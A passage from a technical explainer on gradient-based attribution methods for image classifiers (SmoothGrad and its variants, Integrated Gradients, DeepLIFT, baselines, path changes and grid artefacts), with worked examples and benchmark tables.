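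Averaging reduces errors less when the copies share them. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the spread of the average is s√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n). With ρ = 0.1, 50 copies reduce the spread only 2.9 times, and adding more copies can never reduce it more than 3.2 times. The noise draws are independent, so the sampling error around the blurred gradient shrinks by a factor of √n. But when σ is too small, the copies and their gradients are almost identical, so the average converges quickly to a map that is nearly as grainy as the original.

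The effect of σ is easiest to see for a function made of waves. A wave a·sin(ωx) has a slope of amplitude aω, so taking the gradient amplifies fast waves. Gaussian blurring multiplies the amplitude by e^(−σ²ω²/2), which suppresses them. The product of these two factors, ω and e^(−σ²ω²/2), is largest at ω = 1/σ, so σ determines which waves dominate the map. The frequency ω here measures how quickly the output varies as a pixel's value changes, not how fine the detail in the picture is. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, describe this as a band-pass filter and warn that maps made with different noise levels can contradict each other. Adjusting σ until the map looks right is therefore risky, because the user may just be selecting the explanation they expected. Smilkov and colleagues chose their range by eye and noted that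 the best noise level depends on the image.

Wide noise also pushes pixel values outside the valid range. Zhou and colleagues made 50 noisy copies of each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with σ set to 20% of the range. On average, 12.62% of the noisy pixel values were out of range, and every picture was affected. A pure white pixel goes out of range half the time. Their alternative, AdaptGrad, sets each pixel's σ to its distance from the nearer limit divided by about 2.24. In an example with evenly distributed pixel values, this cut the expected out-of-range share from 16% to 1.4%.

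AdaptGrad has its own drawbacks. It adds no noise to pure black or pure white pixels, and because the noise depends on the image, each map explains a differently blurred function. The evaluation measured properties of the maps such as sparseness and entropy, but did not test whether the maps predict the effect of changing pixels. A noisy photograph is also unlike the training data, even if every pixel value is valid. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise during training as well as when computing the maps gave the most coherent results. This exposes the network to noisy images during training, but it doesn't help explain a network already trained without noise.

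### Averaging squares and taking variances

Two variants use the same noisy copies but combine the gradients differently. SquareGrad, also called SmoothGrad-Squared, averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients. The mean of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so the two methods give nearly the same result when the mean gradient is small. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) reports that the mean gradient is small for many images.

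Both can rank pixels very differently from SmoothGrad. Take four noisy copies and two pixels, one with a steady gradient and one whose gradient keeps changing sign:

| Method | Gradients 2, 2, 2, 2 | Gradients 3, −3, 3, −3 |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 2 | 0 |
| SquareGrad | 4 | 9 |
| VarGrad | 0 | 9 |

SmoothGrad averages out fluctuations in the gradient across the noisy copies, while SquareGrad and VarGrad give higher scores to features whose gradients fluctuate more. On a linear model, VarGrad is zero for every feature, however strongly the output depends on it. Seo and colleagues showed more generally that the series expansion of VarGrad contains only higher derivatives, not the gradient itself. Mehrpanah and colleagues extend their band-pass formula to squared gradients, but the extension can't be right for a simple wave. Squared gradients don't cancel when averaged, so a fast wave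 with amplitude a and angular frequency ω still contributes about a²ω²/2 however wide the noise is.

The names also cause confusion. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) defines SmoothGrad-Squared as the square of the average, which would give the two pixels scores of 4 and 0.

Even so, the variants did far better than SmoothGrad when Hooker and colleagues tested them by removing the highest-ranked pixels and retraining. They used a ResNet-50, 15 noisy copies per image and five retrained networks for each result. The table gives test accuracy after removing 90% of pixels, and lower accuracy means a better ranking.

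| Ranking of pixels | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 84.54% | 66.65% |
| Random | 68.37% | 38.12% |
| Input gradient | 78.36% | 56.08% |
| SmoothGrad | 83.14% | 65.02% |
| SquareGrad | 8.34% | 12.40% |
| VarGrad | 15.69% | 9.23% |

On both datasets, SmoothGrad's ranking was worse than a random one and worse than that of the single gradient it was meant to improve. This is partly because a signed ranking puts strongly negative gradients last. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still included those where a brighter value would lower the score most, and these evidently carry a lot of information about the class. The sign explains only part of the result, because squaring a single gradient, which removes the sign, made its ranking only slightly better than random.

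Hooker and colleagues did not explain the rest of the gain, but they noticed that SquareGrad and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while other methods removed pixels scattered across the image. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so removing a whole region destroys more information than removing scattered pixels. Some of the gain may therefore come from how concentrated the maps are, whether or not the original network relied on each pixel.

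Squaring removes the gradient's sign, so the map no longer distinguishes pixels whose brightness raises the score from pixels whose brightness lowers it. How much this matters depends on the data. In MNIST the digits are always white, so a positive gradient is evidence for the class. Smilkov and colleagues point out that in ordinary photographs the sign can depend on the background: a ball tends to have positive gradients if it is white on a dark background and negative ones if it is dark on a bright background. They found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. Fluctuations still cancel if the absolute value is taken after averaging.

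### Replacing ReLU with softplus

One can also smooth the network directly. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) arrived at this idea in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* while showing that saliency maps are easy to forge. They altered a picture of a dog almost imperceptibly, so that the network's output barely changed but the saliency map matched that of a cat picture. The attack worked on six attribution methods and four architectures.

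They traced the weakness to curvature. A ReLU network's surfaces of constant output have sharp kinks, and the gradient changes direction abruptly at each one. Their repair keeps the trained weights but replaces every ReLU, only while computing the explanation, with

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

The derivative of softplus, 1/(1 + e^(−βz)), rises gradually from 0 to 1, whereas the ReLU's derivative jumps. Softplus bends gently when β is small and approaches the ReLU as β grows. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, between two inputs with the same output, the gradient's direction changes by at most a constant times β times the distance between them along the surface of inputs that share that output. They found that a β of around 1 works well in practice.

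Softplus and SmoothGrad are exactly linked for a single ReLU. When noise is added to the ReLU's input, its average derivative is the probability that the noisy input is positive. If the noise has a logistic distribution, a bell curve close to the Gaussian, that probability is exactly the derivative of softplus. In the two-input network, softplus with β = 1 gives a gradient of (1.63, 4.33), close to the (1.74, 4.19) from Gaussian noise with σ = 1. The proof does not extend to deeper networks, where input noise shifts many units together but softplus rounds each one separately. Dombrowski and colleagues still found that the two methods produced similar maps in deeper networks and resisted manipulation about equally well. Softplus needs only one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50.

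A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019) asked whether a map computed with a different activation still explains the original network. The objection is serious because softplus is always larger than ReLU, so it changes the forward pass too. In the two-input network the output rises from 10 to 10.39, and in a deep network such shifts can build up from layer to layer. SmoothGrad also explains a substitute, but its substitute is the original network's average output over noisy copies of the input. A map that resists manipulation can still explain the network poorly. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) avoids the mismatch by reducing curvature during training, so the smoother network is the one in use.

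### Smoothing attributions to training images

SmoothGrad is still used for new kinds of attribution. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) attributes the prediction for a test image to parts of a training image. It computes the cosine similarity between the two images' loss gradients with respect to the weights, then differentiates that similarity with respect to the training image's pixels. The resulting maps are noisy, so the method averages them over noisy copies of the training image while keeping the test image fixed. The paper recommends settings close to SmoothGrad's original ones, with σ at 5–20% of the range and about 50 copies.

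The paper tested the smoothed maps on 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images. For each pair, the model took one training step on a training image with only its top-ranked pixels kept, and the loss on the test image was measured. Keeping the top 20% of pixels lowered the loss by 0.078, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The advantage was no longer statistically significant when 70% of the pixels were kept. The maps therefore identify influential pixels, but the test didn't include unsmoothed maps, so it cannot show how much SmoothGrad contributed.

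### Errors that averaging cannot remove

SmoothGrad has the same faults as whatever method it averages. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) tests whether a map stays the same under an input transformation that should not matter, such as a constant shift that the first layer's bias cancels. The plain gradient passes this test and input × gradient fails it, both with and without smoothing.

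SmoothGrad also does not remove the variation between retrained networks. Averaging over more noisy copies brings the map closer to one network's blurred gradient, but retraining produces a network with a different blurred gradient. Woerl and colleagues found that SmoothGrad maps from separately trained networks could still highlight qualitatively different features.

Flat gradients are another problem, which Smilkov and colleagues treat as separate from noise. The earlier function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is flat above x = 1. If the input range is 0 to 2 and σ is 20% of it, or 0.4, a noisy copy of x = 2 has only a 0.6% chance of landing on the sloping part. In about 73% of runs with 50 copies, none do, and SmoothGrad gives a score of exactly zero. The expected score is 0.006, but the average slope between 0 and 2 is 0.5.

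## Saturation, where important features get near-zero gradients

A feature is saturated if its local gradient is near zero even though removing it would change the output a lot, as with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. A smoother example is f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises steeply from x = 0 and then levels off. At x = 1 the output is 0.993, and all of that is due to x, since the output at the baseline x = 0 is 0. But the gradient at x = 1 is 5e^(−5) = 0.034, so input × gradient is also 0.034, about a thirtieth of the true contribution.

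Gradients can also vanish when either of two features would be enough. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give the example of a small ReLU network that computes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂)

For positive inputs, the output y equals i₁ + i₂ until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. At i₁ = i₂ = 1, the gate is closed, so both gradients are zero. Removing either input alone doesn't reveal its importance either, because y stays at 1. It drops to 0 only when both are removed. If a classifier treated a car's two headlights this way, the saliency map would highlight neither of them.

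### Saturation in a trained classifier

In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) looked for saturation in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer ImageNet classifier. They took thirty random images and gradually brightened each one from black to its normal intensity. The probability of the top class levelled off for every image, and for most at about 20% of full brightness. It levelled off even when the final probability was well below 1.

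One image showed a reflex camera, which the network recognised with probability 0.994. Most pixels with large gradients were left of or above the camera. When Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.997, so the recognition did not depend on them. At low brightness, where the probability was still rising with brightness, the largest gradients were on the camera itself.

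Saturated gradients are known to hold back training, so it is surprising at first to find them in an accurate network like GoogLeNet. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the gradients of important features are large early in training and shrink only once the network has learned those features well. If so, saturation is worst for the network's most confident predictions.

### Explaining the logit or the probability

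A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns the class scores (logits) into probabilities that add up to 1. If the chosen class has probability p, the derivative of p with respect to that class's logit is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p = 0.5, but only 0.000999 when p = 0.999. Explaining a probability of 0.999 therefore multiplies the gradient of that class's logit by about 0.001.

Within one image this factor is the same for every pixel, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The other classes' logits can affect it, however, because the full gradient is

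∇p = p(1 − p) · (∇s − r)

where s is the chosen class's logit and r is the average of the other logits' gradients, weighted by their probabilities. The factor also makes scores hard to compare between images, since a more confident prediction gets a fainter map.

Measuring larger changes instead of slopes does not solve this. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a two-class output σ(x₁ + x₂), where σ is the sigmoid function, which equals 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large inputs. With x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, the output rises by 0.5, so x₁ gets a score of 0.5. With both inputs at 100, the output again rises by 0.5, but the two inputs split it, so each scores 0.25. The score for x₁ halves even though its contribution to the logit doubles.

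For these reasons, practitioners usually explain the logit, and Sarpong and Commey define the function to be explained as the logit. But a pixel that raises every class's logit equally then gets credit even though it leaves the probabilities unchanged. More generally, two models can make identical predictions but have different logit gradients. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest removing the part common to all classes by subtracting each feature's average contribution over them. Logits can also saturate, as they did in GoogLeNet, where the activations of intermediate layers levelled off too.

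### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients (IG) adds up the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input, so that it includes the steep part. Let F be the output, x the input and x′ the baseline. The straight line between them consists of the points x′ + α(x − x′), as α goes from 0 to 1. For a photograph and a black baseline, these are copies of the picture at increasing brightness. By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at the rate

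dF/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ

Now integrate both sides from α = 0 to α = 1. The left side becomes F(x) − F(x′), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The right side, which is the line integral of the gradient, becomes a sum with one term per feature:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα

with the derivative taken at x′ + α(x − x′). These terms are the attributions, and completeness follows at once because they add up to F(x) − F(x′).

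For f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), the integral of 5e^(−5α) from 0 to 1 is 1 − e^(−5) ≈ 0.993, which equals the change in output from x = 0 to x = 1. For the two redundant inputs, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so each input gets an attribution of 0.5.

The first result is a weak test of IG because, with only one input, completeness allows only one answer. The two-input network from the first section is a harder test. Between (0, 0) and (3, 1), its hidden values are z₁ = 5α and z₂ = −2α, which never change sign, so the gradient is constant at (2, 4). IG therefore gives 6 and 4, the same as input × gradient, although removing the features lowers the output by 3 and 4, respectively. This happens in every ReLU network without bias terms when the baseline is zero, because shrinking the input shrinks every hidden value without changing its sign. In such a network,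 IG needs many more passes than input × gradient to produce the same map.

Any other path would also give a complete attribution, by the same argument. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) justify the straight line by symmetry. Two features should get equal scores if swapping them never changes the function's output and their values are equal to each other in both the baseline and the input. The straight line is the only fixed path that guarantees this for every function.

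Averaging over several paths can also guarantee it, but may give a different answer. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a zero baseline, IG gives all the credit to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller input along the whole line from the baseline. Changing the inputs from zero to their final values one at a time, and averaging over both orders, gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues say that which answer to prefer is somewhat subjective.

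### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues' method, DeepLIFT, avoids the integral. It runs the network on the actual input and on a reference input, which is another name for the baseline, and records how much each unit's activation differs between the two. A single backward pass then replaces the derivative of each ReLU with a ratio of finite differences:

multiplier = change in the unit's output / change in the unit's input

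Suppose the reference for the network with redundant inputs is (0, 0). When the inputs change to (1, 1), the ReLU's input, 1 − i₁ − i₂, falls from 1 to −1, and its output falls from 1 to 0. The ReLU's multiplier is the change in output divided by the change in input, (−1)/(−2) = 0.5, whereas its derivative at (1, 1) is 0. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so the multiplier for each network input is (−1) · 0.5 · (−1) = 0.5. Each input changes by 1 and gets a score of 0.5, and the two scores add up to the full change in y.

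Finite differences also prevent sudden jumps in attribution scores. For a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10), input × gradient gives x a score of 0 when x is just below 10 and a score slightly above 10 when x is just above 10, even though the output is still close to zero. With a reference input of zero, DeepLIFT's score equals the output, so it rises gradually.

The main weakness is that the scores depend on how the network is wired. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks that have the same output for every input:

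| Network | DeepLIFT at (3, 1) | IG at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) | 2, −1 | 1.5, −0.5 |

IG uses only the gradient of the whole function, so it cannot tell the two apart.

DeepLIFT's basic rule, like IG, gives all the credit for a minimum to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats the positive and negative influences on a unit separately. It measures the effect of each with and without the other and averages the two results, which splits the credit for a minimum equally between the inputs.

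Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on MNIST by erasing up to 20% of an image's pixels to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3. RevealCancel was best at identifying which pixels to erase. IG did about as well as input × gradient, so they concluded that saturation is uncommon on MNIST. Taken with the GoogLeNet result, this shows that how much correcting for saturation helps depends on the network and the data.

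### Choosing a baseline

IG and DeepLIFT both explain the difference between the network's output for an input and its output for a baseline, so the attributions depend on which baseline the user chooses. In the two-input network, IG gives (6, 4) with a baseline of (0, 0) but (3, 0) with a baseline of (0, 1). Neither is wrong, because the first explains why the output is 10 rather than 0, and the second explains why it is 10 rather than 7.

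The choice of baseline is harder to justify for images. IG multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a black pixel gets a score of exactly zero with a black baseline, even if the classifier recognised the object because it is black. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison by Sturmfels and colleagues in which black, white, blurred and random baselines made IG emphasise entirely different regions of the same image.

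Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a near-zero score and no signal. The second condition is necessary because a picture of a microscope, altered imperceptibly to fool the network, can have a near-zero score for "elephant". Using that picture as the baseline would leave traces of the microscope in the map. They also defend a vector of zeros as the baseline for text. No real word has that vector as its representation, or embedding, but unimportant words tend to end up with small embeddings. Shrikumar and colleagues chose zeros for MNIST because the background is black, and for DNA they chose either the average frequency of each letter or shuffled copies of the sequence.

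No single baseline works best on every dataset. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) scored IG maps by how well they matched human annotations, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaging over two random baselines scored higher than using a black baseline on ImageNet photographs (0.689 to 0.655), but lower on retina scans (0.791 to 0.833).

Some methods avoid picking a baseline by hand. Yavari and colleagues, for instance, change the image step by step towards a different classification and accumulate gradients along the way. The explanation still depends on a comparison, now with the image where this process ends, but the user no longer chooses that image directly.

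### Gradients from the flat part of the path

IG scores can come largely from parts of the path where the output does not rise, because completeness constrains only the sum of the scores. Suppose two pixels each increase by 1 along the path, and the gradient is (2, −2) over the last 70% of it. The output is constant over that stretch, but the stretch still adds 1.4 to one pixel's score and −1.4 to the other's.

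Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured how much this matters. They split each path where the logit first reached 90% of its total rise, then computed separate maps for the rising and flat parts. The table gives averages over 2,500 ImageNet images, with a zero baseline and 200 steps. To measure faithfulness, they blanked pixels once from highest attribution to lowest and once in reverse, then took the area between the two output curves. A larger area means a more faithful map.

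| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of the path in the rising part | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Size of flat-part map ÷ size of rising-part map | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| Faithfulness, rising part only | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Faithfulness, whole path (IG) | 0.249 | 0.146 | 0.128 |
| Faithfulness, flat part only | 0.157 | 0.088 | 0.081 |

The part of the path that accounts for only a tenth of the rise in output dominates the map, because it contributes more gradients, though each is smaller. Miglani and colleagues call the variant that keeps only the rising part Split IG. It was modestly more faithful than ordinary IG on all three networks and less sensitive to small changes in the image. However, its scores add up to only 90% of the change in output.

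The usual preference for logits has a drawback here. Integrating the gradient of the probability would multiply the logit's gradient at each point by p(1 − p), which reduces the flat part's contribution when p is close to 1. Miglani and colleagues point out that this does not always help, since a probability that levels off at a lower value can amplify that contribution instead.

Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that the gradient stays large where the output is flat because every point on the path is close to images with much higher and much lower scores. The network is therefore very sensitive to some changes, but not to the change in brightness along the path. In their measurements, the whole gradient was around ten times larger than its component along the path. Gradients at different points on the path tend to be correlated, so the rest of the gradient accumulates as noise instead of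 averaging out, as it would if its directions were random.

*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) proposes concentrating on the part of the path where the output rises, and gives an example in which the gradient 2% of the way along the path was an excellent explanation by itself. But an image 2% of the way from the baseline looks almost nothing like a photograph. The output can change fastest where the inputs are least like the training data, and it is uncertain how much the network's behaviour there reveals about its behaviour on the real image.

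### Too few steps

A program cannot compute the integral exactly, so it averages the gradient over a finite number of points. For f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), where the exact answer is 0.993, the error depends on both the number of steps and where in each step the program takes the gradient:

| Steps | Gradient at the end of each step | Gradient at the middle of each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.410 |
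| 10 | 0.766 | 0.983 |
| 50 | 0.944 | 0.993 |
| 200 | 0.981 | 0.993 |

With one step and the gradient taken at its end, IG is the same as input × gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues took the gradient at the end of each step and found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, but a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the change in output and using more steps if they don't. The check takes little compute and is worth doing, but it can miss errors that cancel between features.

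### Changing the path

Kapishnikov and colleagues' Guided IG changes the path to avoid noisy regions. At each step, among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, it moves only the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients towards the image, leaving those with larger gradients for later. The scores are still complete, because this holds for every path.

To isolate the noise, Kapishnikov and colleagues built closed paths that start at an image, pass through two random points and return to the image. Each pixel's score should average zero over all such paths. Across 10,000 paths, the mean squared error of Guided IG was about a fifth to a quarter of IG's on two networks and just over a quarter on a third network.

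But the new path can divide credit badly. In a slightly modified version of the redundant network, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − 1.01i₂), the gradient for i₁ is slightly smaller than the gradient for i₂. If the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) changes one input at a time, Guided IG therefore moves i₁ first, all the way to 1. This raises y to 1 and turns the ReLU off, so i₁ gets a score of 1 and i₂ gets 0, although i₂ has the larger weight. IG gives them 0.498 and 0.502.

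Anchors reduce this problem. They are points on the straight line that the guided path has to pass through, and a single anchor halfway along restores an equal split in this example. They matter in practice too, as the match with human annotations shows:

| Method, black baseline | ImageNet photographs (Inception) | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.643 |
| IG | 0.655 | 0.833 |
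| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.863 |
| IG averaged over noisy copies | 0.773 | 0.637 |

On photographs, averaging IG over noisy copies of the image did better than changing the path. On retina scans, averaging and unanchored paths both did much worse than plain IG. The lesions can be tiny, which may be why smoothing hurts.

These scores measure whether the map covers the right object, but the classifier may not have relied on that object. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* later found that Guided IG had a worse deletion score than ordinary IG on all six networks tested. Guided IG was also about twenty times slower per step, because each point on its path depends on the previous one, so the program cannot process the points together.

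*IG2* (2024) changes both the path and the baseline, using gradients to construct a counterfactual image for comparison. For max(x₁, x₂), a straight path on which x₂ is always the smaller input gives x₂ no credit, but a counterfactual baseline of (0, 1) gives it some.

### Reweighting the path

Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG) keeps the straight path but changes how each step's effect is shared out. It measures the change in output at step k and gives feature i the share wᵢ:

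ERIGᵢ = Σₖ wᵢ · [F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₋₁)], where wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

Here xₖ is the k-th point on the path, gᵢ is the gradient for feature i at that point, and τ is a constant called the temperature. Of all the ways to divide the credit that put a given amount of weight on squared gradients, this one has the highest entropy, meaning it is the most even. A step that doesn't change the output adds nothing to any score, however large the gradients are, so the method directly addresses the problem Miglani and colleagues found.

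The rule gives credit even to features that don't affect the network's output. Suppose two features have gradients of 2 and 0, the second because the output doesn't depend on it. With τ = 3, the paper's default, their shares are 0.79 and 0.21, whereas IG would give the second feature zero. At a very high temperature, all features get nearly the same score, so the scores are stable but uninformative. The appropriate τ also depends on the units of the input, because rescaling the pixel values rescales the squared gradients.

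In tests on six ImageNet networks, with 200 steps and a black baseline, ERIG beat ordinary IG on both insertion and deletion for every network. But an earlier method, IDGI, which makes the shares proportional to gᵢ², did about as well. ERIG led the strongest competitor by only 0.44% on average across the fidelity measures. Most of the gain over IG therefore seems to come from dividing up actual changes in output according to squared gradients, which both methods do, rather than from the entropy term.

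ERIG's maps matched the outlines of objects about 28% better than the next-best method's, and the paper reports that they were about 55 times more stable under small changes to the image. The stability figure probably overstates ERIG's advantage, because two of the three measures behind it record the absolute change in the map and so favour maps with small values. ERIG's lead ranged from 1.4 to 12.7 times on the third measure, which divides the change by the size of the map. Even that measure favours a method that gives every pixel a similar score, because the part the scores share hardly changes and makes the relative change look small. The paper's noise measure also depends on scale. Dividing any map by ten improves its score by 2 points, and ERIG led by 6.7 to 10.5 points.

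A test on FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic birds assembled from known parts, avoids the problem of scale. It compares how the map ranks the parts with how much the logit drops when each part is deleted. ERIG ranked the parts better than IG on all three networks, but came second each time, once to IDGI and twice to SmoothGrad.

The choice of baseline still matters. Replacing a black baseline with Gaussian noise cut the overlap with the object by three quarters on one transformer, EVA-02, but hardly changed it on a ResNet. The sign of the gradient, which squaring discards, also matters. Restoring it increased the overlap on all six ImageNet networks, from 0.16 to 0.25 on the ResNet, but worsened every network's insertion and deletion scores.

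## Grid patterns from strides and pooling

Integrated Gradients and its variants change where a program computes the gradient, but every gradient still passes back through the same layers. In most convolutional classifiers, some of those layers reduce the height and width of their input. A ResNet50, for example, halves both five times, which turns a 224×224 image into a 7×7 grid of activations. These layers often give neighbouring positions different weights or skip some positions. In the backward pass, this leaves a regular pattern of high and low values in the gradient, which researchers call a checkerboard artefact. The word "artefact" is debatable, because the network's output may actually depend more on some positions than on others.

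### Strided convolutions

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the picture and computes a weighted sum at each stop. The stride is the distance between stops. With a stride of 2, the kernel stops at every second pixel in each direction, so the output is half as tall and half as wide.

Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give an example that is easy to check by hand. Every pixel of a 16×16 image equals 1, and the kernel has weights 1 and 1 in its top row and 1 and −1 in its bottom row. With a stride of 2, the output at stop (i, j) is

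z(i, j) = x(2i, 2j) + x(2i, 2j+1) + x(2i+1, 2j) − x(2i+1, 2j+1)

The gradient of the summed outputs follows in three steps:

1. Each of the 64 outputs is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, so their sum y is 128.
2. The 2×2 windows don't overlap, so each pixel enters exactly one output, with exactly one weight.
3. The derivative of y with respect to a pixel is therefore that weight. It is −1 for the bottom right pixel of each window and 1 for the other three.

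The gradient repeats every two pixels:

```
1   1   1   1  ...
1  -1   1  -1  ...
1   1   1   1  ...
1  -1   1  -1  ...
```

The picture is blank, so this pattern cannot come from its content. The calculation is linear, so any other picture would give the same gradient. With a stride of 1, every pixel away from the border would be multiplied once by each of the four weights, and its derivative would be their sum, 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.

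The windows of larger kernels overlap, which can make the gradient uneven in another way. A kernel three pixels wide with a stride of 2 covers pixels 0 to 2, then 2 to 4, then 4 to 6. Away from the border, even-numbered pixels fall in two windows and odd-numbered pixels in one. In two dimensions these counts multiply, so a pixel can fall in one, two or four windows. If all nine weights are 1, some pixels get four times the gradient of others.

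*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) studied uneven overlap mainly in networks that generate images. These networks enlarge an image with a transposed convolution, in which each input value adds a scaled copy of the kernel to a larger output. The backward pass of an ordinary convolution is the same operation, so it can produce the same patterns.

The most extreme case is a 1×1 kernel with a stride of 2, which uses one pixel from each 2×2 block and so sends gradient to only one position in four. *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (Herdt, Schmidt et al., 2023) points out that ResNet34 and ResNet50 both contain such layers. These layers are on the skip connections, and a 3×3 convolution on the main branch still sends gradient to the other positions, though they receive it through fewer routes.

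Each further halving adds a coarser grid. A stride-2 layer applied to an already halved image leaves a pattern that repeats every 4 input pixels, and later stride-2 layers add patterns that repeat every 8, 16 and 32.

### Max-pooling and average-pooling

Pooling layers shrink the picture without any learned weights. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each window, and average-pooling keeps the mean. Suppose a 2×2 window contains the values 5, 4.9, 2 and 1, and a backward signal of 1 arrives from the layer above:

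| Value in the window | 5 | 4.9 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient through max-pooling | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient through average-pooling | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both rows are exact derivatives. Average-pooling spreads the signal evenly, while max-pooling gives all of it to the largest value. The largest value can be in any corner of its window, so max-pooling leaves scattered spikes instead of a neat grid. When Odena and colleagues used gradients to alter images, they saw the regular pattern alongside a less organised one, which they believed max-pooling caused.

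Gradients through max-pooling also misrepresent redundant features. If a pooling window contains the values 5 and 4.9, setting the 5 to zero lowers the output only to 4.9, yet input × gradient gives the 5 a score of 5 and the 4.9 a score of 0. A slight change to the image can reverse their order, which moves the high score to the other position.

### High frequencies in trained and untrained networks

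In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) measured how grainy attribution maps are. They used the Fourier transform, which expresses a map as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the map, and high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next. For each method, they averaged the wave amplitudes over 1,000 ImageNet images and over all directions to get one curve of amplitude against frequency, then fitted a straight line to it. The closer the line's downward slope is to zero, the grainier the maps.

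Gradient-based methods gave grainier maps than perturbation methods, which change the input and measure the output without computing gradients. RISE, a perturbation method, hides random parts of the picture and scores each pixel based on the outputs when that pixel is visible.

Muzellec and colleagues traced the gradient back through a ResNet50 to find the source of the grain. The slope jumped towards zero at each downsampling step and stayed fairly stable between steps. An untrained ResNet50 had almost the same profile, which suggests that the architecture produces the high frequencies. A version with average pooling had much less high-frequency power.

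Muzellec and colleagues conclude that max-pooling is a primary source, but the ResNet50 evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The jumps come from comparing gradients of different sizes, and they themselves warn against comparing slopes across sizes. Comparing the original network with the average-pooling version at the same layer avoids that problem. However, the average-pooling version also replaced the strided convolutions, so this comparison cannot separate their effect from that of max-pooling.

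Their tests on VGG16 are more informative because all its convolutions have a stride of 1. The high frequencies again appeared at the max-pooling layers. Switching to average-pooling reduced them, as did setting the max-pooling stride to 1, but raising that stride from 2 to 4 made little difference. Max-pooling therefore adds high frequencies, and part of this effect depends on its stride.

### Filtering the gradient with FORGrad

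Muzellec and colleagues' repair, FORGrad, removes the high frequencies before the attribution method uses the gradient:

1. Compute the gradient and take its Fourier transform.
2. Set every wave above a cut-off frequency to zero.
3. Transform the result back and use it in place of the original gradient.

The best cut-off varies with the network and the attribution method, so they tuned it separately for each combination. They used 1,280 ImageNet validation images to try cut-offs from 224, which keeps everything, down to almost zero. They chose the cut-off with the highest faithfulness score, which they define as the insertion score minus the deletion score. They then tested the filter on 1,280 other images.

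| Method on ResNet50 | Score without filter | Score with FORGrad | Seconds per 100 images (filtered, except RISE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| Input × gradient | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 | 7.05 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 41.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 48.3 |
| SquareGrad | 0.36 | 0.36 | 40.9 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 40.6 |
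| RISE | 0.41 | – | 626 |

The filter improved most methods considerably. The filtered input gradient scored higher than unfiltered SmoothGrad and took about a fiftieth of the time. Filtered SmoothGrad came within 0.04 of RISE in about a thirteenth of the time. SquareGrad and VarGrad, which already scored 0.36, did not improve.

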